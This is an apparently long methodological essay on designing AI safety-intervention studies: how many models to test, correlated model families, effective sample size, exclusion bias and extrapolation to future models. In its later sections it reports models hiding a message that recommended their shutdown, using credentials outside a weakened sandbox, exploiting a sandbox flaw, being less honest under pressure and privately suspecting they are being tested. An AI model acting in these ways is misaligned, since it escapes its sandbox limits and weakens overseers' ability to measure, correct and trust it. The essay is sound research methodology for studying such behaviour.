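Safety teams normally know in advance which direction counts as an improvement. A team that doesn't know would usually test both directions and double the smaller p-value. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025) proved in *Directional replicability* that the simple version doesn't need this doubling when u is greater than (k + 1)/2, as it is for a claim about three models out of four.

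### The spread between models

The number of models also affects how precisely a team can estimate tau and how wide its prediction interval must be. The next table assumes that effects are normally distributed and that the team used enough prompts to make sampling error negligible.

| Models | 95% interval for tau, as a multiple of its estimate | Half-width of the 95% prediction interval, in standard deviations |
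|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 59 | 0.85 to 1.2 | 2.0 |

The prediction interval narrows quickly as the first few models are added, but barely narrows beyond 20. In version B, four models gave an interval from about −3 to 24 points. Ten models with the same average and spread would have given about 1 to 20, which excludes harm.

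Much of this apparent precision comes from assuming a normal distribution. With that assumption, ten models with this average and spread can give a 95% prediction interval that excludes harm. Without it, ten successes show only that at least 74% of models benefit, and showing that at least 95% benefit would take 59 successes with no failures.

### More models or more prompts

Adding a model usually costs more than adding a prompt. The team may need to rent hardware, refit the intervention, and check the judge's accuracy on the new model's responses. Suppose these fixed costs equal the cost of running C prompts through both arms. For a given budget, the standard error of the average is smallest when the number of prompts per arm is

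n = √(C × v)/τ,

where v/n is the sampling variance of one model's effect. With rates near 50%, v is about 5,000 in squared percentage points. If tau is 4 points and adding a model costs as much as 1,000 prompts, the best choice is about 560 prompts per arm, with the rest of the budget spent on more models. If adding a model costs a hundred times more, as it might for a training method, the best number is about 5,600. A hundredfold increase in the cost of a model therefore justifies only ten times as many prompts.

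The same preference holds in psychology. Rouder and Haaf (2018), in *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, concluded that researchers gain more power from adding people than from adding trials per person.

Adding prompts helps more than adding models when the claim depends on detecting the effect in each model separately. In the 2021 simulations by Ince and colleagues, the power to detect an average effect depended mostly on the number of participants, and extra trials hardly mattered beyond about 100 per participant. The estimated prevalence of the effect depended mostly on the number of trials, because detecting a weak effect in an individual takes many trials. A minimum-effect test in each model needs many prompts for the same reason.

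Measuring rare behavior also takes many prompts. If a model acts unsafely on 1% of prompts, a test with 310 prompts will produce about three unsafe responses, too few to tell whether an intervention halved the rate. With 5,000 prompts, there would be about 50.

Temkit's data make a stronger case for more models than for more prompts. The test items accounted for 6.6% of the variance in the effect of earlier answers, and the models for 2.6%, but the study had 63 items and only 12 models. After dividing each share by the number of units, the models contributed about twice as much as the items to the uncertainty in the average.

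The 2.6% is also larger than it sounds, because it implies a tau of about 0.16 standard deviations, almost as large as the average effect of 0.17. Temkit's 95% interval for the size of the average effect, 0.13 to 0.21, accounts for the choice of items but not of models. Accounting for both would make the interval roughly three times as wide. It would still exclude zero, but the estimate of the average effect in other models would be much less precise.

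### Published thresholds and pilot studies

The number of models needed depends on the claim. Detecting an average effect takes fewer models when the effect is large compared with tau. Bounding the share of models that benefit takes the same number whatever the size of the effect, once the team can reliably detect a benefit in each model. A claim about only the tested models has no minimum number.

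Lin treats results from fewer than five models as essentially descriptive and suggests at least about 20 models for a regression that estimates how much models vary. With fewer than about 20, common methods of correcting for grouped data can also produce standard errors that are too small. These thresholds are based on an analogy with research on groups of people, and Lin warns that no single cutoff separates safe from unsafe analyses. But they are consistent with the table above, where tau could be almost three times its estimate with five models but only about 1.5 times with 20.

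Another option is to run a pilot study first to estimate how much results vary. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests this rather than setting a fixed number of repetitions for an experiment.

A pilot with few models gives only a rough estimate of how many models a larger study needs. Suppose the team treats version B as a pilot and wants to estimate the average effect to within 2 points either way. Based on the spread of the four effects, the team would need about 17 models. But four effects give only an imprecise estimate of the spread, so the right number could be anywhere from 8 to about 200.

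*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) presents a more general method of planning from pilot data. It defines a study as externally valid if two independent repetitions of the same size would probably give similar results. The researcher defines "similar" by choosing a kernel, a function that scores how alike two results are. For example, a kernel might compare only which alternative came first, or it might compare the whole ranking.

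The method works in these steps:

1. Run a small number of experiments, such as ten.
2. Draw many pairs of imaginary smaller studies from the results and measure how much the two studies in each pair differ.
3. Find the difference that 95% of the pairs stay below. In theory, this shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of experiments n grows.
4. Extend this curve to find the n at which the difference falls within the chosen tolerance.
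5. If n is larger than the number of experiments already run, run more and repeat.

In a test on artificial rankings, pilots of ten experiments led to studies whose chance of agreeing with a repetition was within 10 percentage points of the intended 95%. In a simulated study of methods for preparing data, the procedure stopped after 20 experiments and estimated that 13 were enough, compared with 12 when it used 30 or 40 experiments. Stopping at the first favorable estimate can end a study too early, so Matteucci and Neumann say researchers could add a safety margin.

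They also applied the method to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. After they removed models and conditions with too many missing results, 45 models remained. They asked, among other things, whether GPT-3 keeps the same rank and whether the same models come out best. They needed more experiments when they required higher confidence and fewer when they accepted larger differences. The number also varied by task and by question.

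These results don't show how many language models a safety study needs, because Matteucci and Neumann sampled subtasks and kept the set of models fixed. A safety team could sample models instead to estimate that number, but a pilot of ten models would include more models than many published safety studies. The estimate would also apply only to models like those in the pilot.

In the BIG-bench analysis, results on some tasks looked reproducible with any number of experiments, which can happen when most models fail most subtasks and therefore tie. A safety pilot could mislead in the same way if most of its models rarely misbehave. The intervention would have almost no effect on those models, so a few models would appear to be enough, even if the effects vary widely among models that do misbehave.

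## How different the models must be

Ten models can provide little more evidence than one if they are closely related. The requirement of 59 successes holds only if the models are independent, which is rarely true in practice.

Models can be related in several ways. Developers release many versions of one base model, and others fine-tune those versions, so all of these models descend from the same weights. Different developers also train on much of the same public text and copy each other's post-training methods. Some train new models on the answers of existing ones, which is called distillation. For example, DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training a Qwen model on answers from its own R1, so that model belongs to both the Qwen and R1 families. If an intervention works unusually well in one Qwen model because of something in its pretraining, it will probably work well in other Qwen models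 too, so testing those adds little evidence that it works in unrelated models.

### The effective number of models

The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the related models tested. Suppose the effects in k models all have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent models, so the effective number is

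k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey research, where people sampled from the same group tend to resemble each other. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five small models that judged whether each of about 63,500 software packages involved cryptography. If the models had voted independently, the number of "yes" votes per package would have had a variance of 0.38. The actual variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.52 between the models' votes. The five models were therefore equivalent to 5/3.1, or about 1.6, independent models.

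Adding more models would hardly have helped, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. The denominator of the formula equals kρ + (1 − ρ), which is larger than kρ when ρ is below 1. At a correlation of 0.52, even a thousand models would count as fewer than two.

The figure of 1.6 probably overstates how redundant the models were, because models also agree when they are right. Five perfect models would agree on every package, and the formula would count them as one.

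A more realistic pattern for interventions is high correlation within each family and none between families. Four models with a correlation of 0.8 count as 4/3.4, or 1.18, independent models, so three such families count as about 3.5. The 0.8 is illustrative, but plausible for some behaviors. In the 150 models that Chang and colleagues studied, differences in pretraining data and pretraining runs accounted for 81% of the variance in vulnerability to jailbreaks. Two models that shared both and differed only in their safety-training run would therefore correlate at about 0.8.

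| Models tested (correlation 0.8 within each family) | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 10 from one family | 1.2 |
| 12 from three families of four | 3.5 |
| 12 from six families of two | 6.7 |
| 12 from twelve families | 12 |

A simple average is even less informative when families differ in size. If ten of twelve models come from one family and the other two are unrelated, the simple average is only as informative as 1.7 independent models. Averaging within each family first, then across families, raises that to 3.2. Testing one model from each family would have given 3, so the nine extra models from the large family add almost nothing to the family-level average and make the simple average worse.

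Long lists of models often include many from the same family. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected safety results for 192 models, of which 36 were Qwen models from Alibaba. If the results of those 36 had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, they would count as about 1.2 independent models.

Similarities between related models also weaken claims about the share of models that benefit. Twelve successes in twelve independent models would show that at least 78% of models benefit. If the twelve came from three families whose members always responded alike, they would count as only three successes. The lower bound would then be 37%, and it would apply to the share of families rather than models.

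### How much models resemble each other

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of resemblance between models, compares their mistakes. It covers the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

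Sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Sharing a base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could check only on the first, raised agreement by 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different developers and architectures. A test on the best model from each of several companies may therefore cover less varied models than it appears to.

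Developers' names don't reliably show whether models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two catalog entries that appeared to be the same model. Researchers can detect such duplicates before a study begins by comparing the models' answers to a few hundred questions.

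Models from different developers can closely resemble each other. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models count as 1.2 independent ones. Spiro suggests shared training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. But the errors would correlate even without these causes, because Spiro calculated them by subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast of an event. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have identical errors. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-ended answers, where 23 models' answers were more alike than people's answers in almost all languages and model families.

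Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found that small models' errors were highly correlated, with no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions requiring rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.833 for same-family pairs and 0.825 for other pairs (p = 0.36). Same-generation pairs were somewhat more alike than others, at 0.871 against 0.824 (p = 0.02). A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate all these figures, and the typical correlation is between 0.64 and 0.67 on measures that limit their influence.

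### Correlated errors are not correlated effects

Those studies measure whether models make the same mistakes, but a claim that an intervention generalizes depends on whether the intervention changes related models by similar amounts. Two models could fail on the same prompts and still respond in opposite ways to a safety instruction.

The target also differs. When models vote on an answer, a mistake they all share moves the vote away from the truth. When a team estimates an intervention's average effect over models of some kind, whatever those models all share is part of the average it wants to know. Only the extra resemblance within families reduces the information. If the correlation is ρ₁ within families and ρ₂ between them, the one to use in the formula is roughly

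(ρ₁ − ρ₂) / (1 − ρ₂).

This is only about 0.05 for the 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested. Those models count as about 1.2 models when they vote as a panel on the right answer, but they would count as about nine in a sample used to estimate the average error of such models, even if all 15 belonged to one family. The shared part becomes a problem only when a claim extends to models that may not share it.

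Few studies have directly measured how interventions' effects correlate across models. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) measured how much adding each of 100 adjectives to prompts changed the accuracy of five models. The adjectives with the largest effects mostly differed from model to model. The exception was OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o-mini, the only pair from the same developer, whose adjective rankings had a correlation of 0.44. With 100 adjectives, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.27 to 0.59.

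That ranking covers only the strength of each effect, and the direction could still reverse from one model to another. The word "academic" was among the most helpful adjectives for o3 and the most harmful for GPT-4o-mini. The individual effects were small, often less than a percentage point, so noise may have hidden some of the similarity between models. Even so, the result is a reason not to predict the direction of an effect from the most closely related model.

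The best evidence on safety comes from a UK AI Security Institute paper, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). It varied 12 features of simulated workplaces and measured how often 23 models from four developers did things that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the AI down. Adding irrelevant content to the workplace increased this behavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's, and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. A team that tested only one developer's models could have concluded that removing irrelevant content improves safety, worsens it, or makes no difference, depending on which developer it chose.

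Other changes had more uniform effects. Giving a model a goal, or a conflict between its goal and people's, increased the behavior in 92% of the cases where the effect was significant. Instructions to avoid misaligned behavior usually reduced it. The family correlation therefore depends on the intervention, so a team can't use an estimate from a study of a different one.

Small studies can't estimate the correlation within families well either. In the DoLa results from the 36-model steering study, three families appear at two sizes each, and the estimated correlation is about 0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to nearly 1. Without a good estimate, a team can report the effective number of models for a range of correlations. Twelve models in three families of four count as 12 independent models if the correlation is zero, 4.8 if it is 0.5 and 3 if it is 1.

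### Analyses that allow for families

A multilevel model splits the differences between models into two parts. The estimated effect in model i of family j is

dᵢⱼ = μ + fⱼ + gᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the average effect, fⱼ is how far the family's average is from it, gᵢⱼ is how far the model is from its family's average, and eᵢⱼ is sampling error. The correlation within families is the variance of f divided by the combined variance of f and g.

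Suppose tau is 4 points and the correlation is 0.8. The standard deviation is then about 3.6 points between families and 1.8 within them. With three families, the standard error of the average can't fall below 3.6/√3, or about 2.1 points, however many models the team tests in each. With one model from each of six families, it is about 1.6 points. Because of this split, a new model from a tested family should also be easier to predict than one from a new developer.

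With few families, the simplest sound method is to average the effects within each family and treat each average as one observation. In version B of the four-model example, the interval for the average effect ran from 4.3 to 16.7 points when all four models counted as independent. If Models 1 and 3 came from one developer and Models 2 and 4 from another, there would be only two observations, 13.5 and 7.5 points, and the interval would run from about −28 to 49. The instruction would still have worked in all four models, but the results would provide almost no evidence about other developers' models.

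A team can also leave out one family at a time to see how much a result depends on each one. The strict anti-cheating prompt that Kouremetis and colleagues tested had an average effect of 24.5 points across 22 models. Without the six Anthropic models, the average would have been 19.6 points.

The same procedure tests how well the other families predict the missing one. In the anti-cheating study, the averages of the six other developers give a 95% prediction interval of about 5 to 34 points for Anthropic's models, whose actual average was 37.7. The other six developers' results all fall within their predicted intervals. If the team instead measures the share of cheating removed, Anthropic's result is unremarkable, but the prompt removed only 35% of cheating in xAI's models, when the other developers' results predict at least 48%. The xAI miss matters more for safety, because a developer relying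 on that prediction would have expected too much protection.

A result can come mostly from one model. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reported that one preregistered effect was concentrated in a small Qwen model, where it was −12.5 points, and described the effect as model-dependent rather than universal. Opposite effects in different model families can also cancel. When Uppadhyay and colleagues pooled seven models, the effect of tokens per word averaged out toward zero.

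Biologists and linguists have dealt with relatedness for longer, because species or languages with a recent common ancestor resemble each other. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes the two main responses. One is to keep only cases that seem unrelated, which discards most of the data and still doesn't guarantee independence. The other is to include the family tree in the analysis. *Quantitative evidence synthesis* gives an equation for doing this in meta-analysis. For each species, the equation includes one deviation that correlates with those of other species according to how closely they are related, and another that is independent.

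For AI models, the team would supply a table of assumed correlations, perhaps 0.9 for two fine-tuned versions of the same weights, 0.4 for two separate base models from one developer and 0 for unrelated models. The effective number of models for a simple average is k² divided by the sum of all entries in the table, including the 1 for each model's correlation with itself. The team can try several tables and report whether the conclusion changes.

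According to *Meta-evaluation of meta-analysis*, ignoring relatedness typically leads to false claims of significance. Software that corrects for it is widely available, but many researchers still don't address the problem. *A meta-evaluation of the quality of reporting and execution in ecological meta-analyses* compares three reviews, in which 66%, 44% and 14% of meta-analyses acknowledged that some of their results were not independent.

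Evolutionary methods fit AI models imperfectly. Models distilled from another developer's model have more than one parent, so their history is not a simple tree. Many developers also keep their models' origins secret. *PhyloLM* (2024) tries to infer the tree from models' outputs, and it recovered the known relationships among five models of the Mistral family. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that the method works, because five models can be arranged in only 15 fully branching trees without a root. *PhyloLM* also notes that an AI model's ancestor may be one of the models under study, whereas the common ancestors of living species are usually extinct.

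### Choosing the models

A team should first define the population of models its claim covers, such as chat models released in the past year, and then test the intervention on models that differ in the properties that could change its effect.

| Property to vary | Reason |
|---|---|
| Developer | Irrelevant content had opposite effects in Anthropic's and Meta's models |
| Base model | Fine-tuned versions of one base model start from the same weights |
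| Size | Harmless training often doubled a small Gemma model's compliance with harmful requests, but a larger one hardly changed after training in English |
| Architecture | Models with the same architecture share more errors |
| Reasoning training | "Academic" helped o3, a reasoning model, and harmed GPT-4o-mini, which is not one |
| Earlier instruction and safety training | Consistency training increased sycophancy in base versions of Llama 3.1 but not in instruction-tuned ones |

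These properties should vary independently. Järviniemi and colleagues divided their models into four groups by capability. All three Meta models were in the least capable group, all three Google models were in the next, and the most capable group contained only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A difference between the groups could therefore reflect the developer instead of capability, and the researchers caution that their findings on differences between models are not conclusive.

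One good design for twelve models is to take a small and a large model from each of six developers. At a family correlation of 0.8, the twelve count as 6.7 independent models. The design also allows six comparisons between a small and a large model that otherwise have much in common. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed a similar method for species in 1985. Differences between two close relatives arose after they split from their common ancestor, so the differences within separate pairs are independent even when the species are not.

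The team should choose the models before it sees any results. It could list every eligible model and draw one or two at random from each developer, so that they form a random sample of the list. Most teams choose models deliberately instead. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) treated its four models as a fixed set because they were chosen deliberately.

The choice of models also matters while a team is designing its test. Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost no misbehavior and had to revise their scenarios until some appeared. If a team revises a scenario until one particular model misbehaves, adding a safety instruction may reduce the misbehavior simply because any new text disturbs a scenario tuned to that model. To reduce such problems, Järviniemi and colleagues picked models at random for each trial revision and randomly varied the scenario's other features.

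The set should include models on which the team expects the intervention to fail, such as those with little safety training or a strong tendency to misbehave. Success on these models supports a broader claim, and failure shows the limits of the claim. Models that already behave almost perfectly are less useful.

A team that tests similar models can predict an intervention's effect on another model more precisely than a team that tests varied ones, but its prediction applies to a narrower range of models. Suppose a team tests ten independent models with ample prompts and finds an average effect of 10 points. If the models are similar and the effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the prediction interval for the next model runs from about 5 to 15 points. If the models are varied and the standard deviation is 6 points, the interval runs from about −4 to 24.

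The wide interval from a varied set of models reflects the uncertainty that a user with an unfamiliar model faces, so it is not a defect of the study. The results may also suggest a narrower claim, for instance that the intervention works in instruction-tuned models. The team should then test that claim on new models.

### Models missing from the results

Many studies test only open-weight models, because the intervention changes weights or activations or because these models are cheaper to run. The results may not hold for closed models, which are often larger and have had different safety training. Zong and colleagues, for example, tested a safety prompt on four open models and nine proprietary ones. They would have reported that the prompt backfires if they had tested only the open models, and that it usually helps if they had tested only the proprietary ones. The difference may be due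 to chance, but a study of only one type of model could not have revealed it.

A team that can test a prompt through a paid interface has little reason to leave out closed models. For methods that need access to weights, the companies that own closed models could run the same experiment and publish the result. Until they do, claims about these methods should cover only open-weight models.

Dropping models in which an intervention failed causes a more direct bias. Suppose a team tests five models, drops the one with the worst result and reports the other four. If the effects are normally distributed, this raises the expected average by about 0.3 tau and makes the effects look more alike. The chance that the next model does worse than all four reported models is one in three, but a reader who doesn't know about the dropped model would put it at one in five.

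Researchers often drop models for reasons that seem unrelated to the outcome, as Fukui did with the Qwen model that failed a pilot check. Missing data can also exclude models. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues listed, 23 lacked results on at least one benchmark and dropped out of the comparisons across benchmarks. Those 23 models are 12% of the list, but they include three of the six Anthropic models.

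A team should therefore report every model it tried, including those it used only in pilots, those it could not get the intervention to run on, and those whose answers it could not score. If it excludes a model from the main analysis, it can give the reason and repeat the analysis with that model counted as a failure, to check whether the claim depends on the exclusion.

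## Extending the claim to models that do not yet exist

A prediction interval assumes exchangeability, meaning that a new model can be treated as another draw from the same population as the tested ones. But developers design new models to differ from old ones. Testing more of today's models narrows the interval but doesn't make it apply to a model trained next year by other methods. A claim about that model must rest on a trend across existing models or on an explanation of why the intervention works, and either can fail.

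### How much one release can change

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's results for successive models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

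These figures are rates of unsafe behavior, which limit how large an intervention's effect can be. An instruction that halved the rate would lower it by 19.5 percentage points in Mythos 5 and by about 1.6 in Mythos 5.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the halving, a team would need about 80 independent scenarios per arm for Mythos 5 and about 1,500 for Mythos 5.2.

Newer models don't improve in every respect. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, released between those two, was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. An outside tester also saw it exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

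Capability also changes between models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. A more capable model may understand a safety instruction better, or it may find more ways around a restriction, so the gain in capability alone isn't enough to predict whether an intervention will work better or worse.

Models also differ in how often they suspect they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or acting with high autonomy. Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude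 models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. The trend is not perfectly clear, because measures of Claude Opus 4.8 disagree. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic found the model voiced awareness of being tested more often than its recent predecessors, but a second measure suggested the opposite.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort a measured effect in either direction. Suppose a model acts unsafely on 50% of prompts when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. Suppose also that a safety instruction changes its behavior only by raising the share of prompts on which it suspects a test from 30% to 60%. The unsafe rate falls from 35% to 20%, but this apparent gain of 15 points would disappear in real use if the model never suspected a test there.

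Suppose instead that the instruction really prevents unsafe behavior on 15% of prompts when the model doesn't suspect a test, and doesn't change how often the model suspects one. The measured effect will be 10.5 percentage points in an older model that suspects a test 30% of the time, and 1.5 points in a newer model that suspects a test 90% of the time. The team might conclude that the instruction no longer works, although its benefit in real use is the same in both models.

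### Extrapolating a trend

If effects seem to change with size or capability, a team can try to project the change forward. Meta-regression adds a moderator, a property of the model that may change the size of the effect, to the random-effects analysis:

dᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here dᵢ is the estimated effect in model i, xᵢ is the moderator, and β₁ is how much the effect changes per unit of the moderator. The term uᵢ now covers only the differences between models that the moderator doesn't explain, and eᵢ is sampling error as before.

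Suppose the four models in version B of the example have these sizes:

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Model 3 | 16 | 15 |
| Model 4 | 32 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 64 | 6 |

The best-fitting straight line falls by 2.4 points each time model size doubles, but the 95% interval for the slope runs from a fall of 7.9 points per doubling to a rise of 3.1 (p = 0.20), so the data are consistent with no trend. A team could still easily report that the instruction works less well in larger models, because size accounts for 64% of the variation in the estimates, and the estimate of tau for the remaining differences falls from 3.7 points to 2.7.

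The prediction becomes less certain as the new model's size moves away from the tested sizes. With x measured in doublings, the half-width of the prediction interval is

t × s × √(1 + 1/k + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

The scatter of the results around the line, s, is 2.8 points. Four models minus two fitted coefficients leaves two degrees of freedom, so t is 4.30. The last term under the root is zero in the middle of the data and grows with the square of the distance from it.

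| Size of the new model (billions of parameters) | Predicted effect (points) | 95% prediction interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 10.5 | −3 to 24 |
| 128 | 4.5 | −15 to 24 |
| 1,024 | −2.7 | −36 to 30 |

For a model with about a trillion parameters, the line predicts slight harm, but the interval includes almost any plausible result.

Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes a straight-line trend. If the team instead fits the line to the logarithms of the effects, the predicted effect shrinks by about 23% with each doubling of model size and never becomes negative. The two curves differ by less than 0.6 points at the four tested sizes, and no realistic amount of data at those sizes would show which is right. At a trillion parameters, the straight line predicts a loss of 2.7 points, while the logarithmic fit predicts a gain of 2.4.

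A team with results from many models can check whether its trends hold over time by fitting the regression to models released before some date, then comparing its predictions for later models with the measured effects. This is a harder test than leaving out models at random, because a random split usually puts models of similar age in both groups. If the regression fails this test, there is little reason to trust its predictions for future models.

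### Properties that change together

A newer model usually differs from an older one in several ways. Suppose only the two larger models in the example had reasoning training (training to work through a problem at length before answering). The average effect is 13.5 points for the two smaller models and 7.5 for the two larger ones. Either size or reasoning training could explain the whole difference.

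The two explanations give different predictions for a small model with reasoning training. It should gain about 13.5 points if size determines the gain, and about 7.5 if reasoning training does. Testing more prompts would not distinguish between the explanations, nor would testing more small models without reasoning training or more large models with it.

When two moderators are strongly but not perfectly correlated, a regression can separate them in principle, at a high price. If their correlation is r, the standard error of each slope grows by a factor of

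1/√(1 − r²).

At a correlation of 0.95, the factor is 3.2, so the team needs about ten times as many models for the same precision. In their medical handbook chapter, Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than about ten studies, and that advice is for a single moderator.

A meta-regression is also an observational comparison, even if each effect comes from a controlled experiment, because nobody assigned sizes to the models at random. A developer can do better by training versions that differ in only one property, such as the same base model with and without reasoning training, and measuring the intervention's effect in each. Outside researchers can rarely afford this with large models, so the companies that build them are in the best position to find out which properties change the effect.

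### Why the intervention works

If every current model shares a feature that a safety intervention depends on, even testing all of them will not reveal the dependence. For example, an instruction could succeed in all 59 independent models tested and then fail in the first new model that lacks the feature.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls such features support factors. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss a program that taught mothers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu how to feed their children better. A similar program in Bangladesh had little success. In many Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so educating mothers had less effect. More trials in Tamil Nadu could not have revealed this, but someone who knew why the program worked there could have asked who controls the food in Bangladesh.

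A safety instruction has support factors too. The model has to recognize that a request is harmful and give the instruction priority over what the user wants. A team can check both conditions in a new model.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a mathematical theory of such inferences, which they call transportability. Researchers draw a diagram of the causes that produce an outcome and mark every point where two populations might differ. The theory then determines whether results from one population, combined with measurements from the other, are enough to calculate the effect in the second. In a simple case, the calculation is a weighted average:

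effect in the new model = Σ (effect in category z) × (share of category z in the new model).

Suppose the instruction reduces unsafe responses by 18 points on requests that a model recognizes as harmful and by 3 points on the rest. The tested models recognize 60% of the requests, so the average effect on them is 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 3, or 12 points. The developer can measure what share of the requests a new model recognizes without testing the instruction, then use the same formula to predict the effect. The predicted reduction is 16.5 points if the new model recognizes 90% of the requests and 6 points if it recognizes 20%.

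The calculation works only if the effect within each category is the same in the new model. If the new model might also follow instructions less faithfully, the diagram needs a second mark, directly on the response. Reweighting by recognition is then not enough, no matter how many old models the team has tested.

Showing that the mechanism operates in the new model remains a serious difficulty. DoLa also had a plausible mechanism, but later tests found no sign of the gradual build-up of knowledge it assumes.

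The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. To know that the mechanism is the same in the new case, researchers may have to learn so much about that case that they no longer need the original evidence. Steel answers that they need to compare only the stages of the mechanism where the two cases are likely to differ. For the safety instruction, they might check recognition and instruction-following in the new model but not how it processes text in general.

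Checking whether a new model has the mechanism an intervention relies on is useful when the check is easier or safer than testing the intervention directly. For example, a developer can measure whether a model recognizes harmful requests before giving it any tools, whereas a direct test of harmful tool use needs a working sandbox. When a direct test is easy, as with a safety instruction, its result in the new model is better evidence than an argument about the mechanism. Understanding the mechanism is most valuable for models that nobody can test yet, because it helps developers identify which differences would be a reason to worry.

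### Moving safety directions into larger models

*PRISM* uses both kinds of evidence. It tested whether a direction learned in the smaller model of a sibling pair changes unsafe behavior in the larger one. Across the three pairs, the larger model had about two to nine times as many parameters.

The researchers first found the direction in the smaller model's activations associated with unsafe tool calls, such as a call that excludes job candidates from poor neighborhoods. They then ran 1,024 inputs, all harmless, through both sibling models and fitted a linear map from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's. Finally, they used the map to translate the direction and shifted the larger model's activations along it, either away from unsafe calls or toward them.

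The table gives the change in the rate of unsafe calls, so negative numbers are improvements. The last column gives the change in accuracy on 914 harmless tasks that require a tool.

| Shift | Family | Smaller model (points) | Larger model (points) | 95% interval, larger model | Harmless tasks, larger model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from unsafe calls | Ministral, 8B to 14B | −6.0 | −7.7 | −12.6 to −1.9 | −0.8 |
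| Away from unsafe calls | Llama, 8B to 70B | −26.5 | −35.2 | −46.5 to −23.2 | 0.0 |
| Toward unsafe calls | Qwen, 9B to 27B | +76.5 | +76.0 | +65.1 to +82.8 | −2.2 |
| Toward unsafe calls | Ministral, 8B to 14B | +6.3 | +3.6 | +1.2 to +7.7 | +0.1 |
| Toward unsafe calls | Llama, 8B to 70B | +19.7 | +27.5 | +22.1 to +33.9 | +0.1 |

There are results for the safer shift in only two model families. Neither Qwen model made any relevant calls in the scenarios used to choose the shift's strength, so the researchers had nothing to reduce and selected no shift. In the final test, Qwen3.5-27B acted unsafely in 1% of responses.

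Judged only by the number of models tested, success in two out of two families is weak evidence that the method makes larger models safer. It gives a 95% lower bound of 22% on the share of families that would benefit. If each family is treated as one observation, the interval for the average effect across families would be wider than the full range from −100 to 100 points.

Shifting Qwen toward harmful behavior showed that the translated direction can strongly influence the larger model, even though the shift toward safer behavior had nothing to improve. The effects also ranked in the same order at both sizes, with Qwen's the largest and Ministral's the smallest. This suggests that a smaller model is a useful guide to its larger sibling, although three pairs would fall in the same order by chance one time in six.

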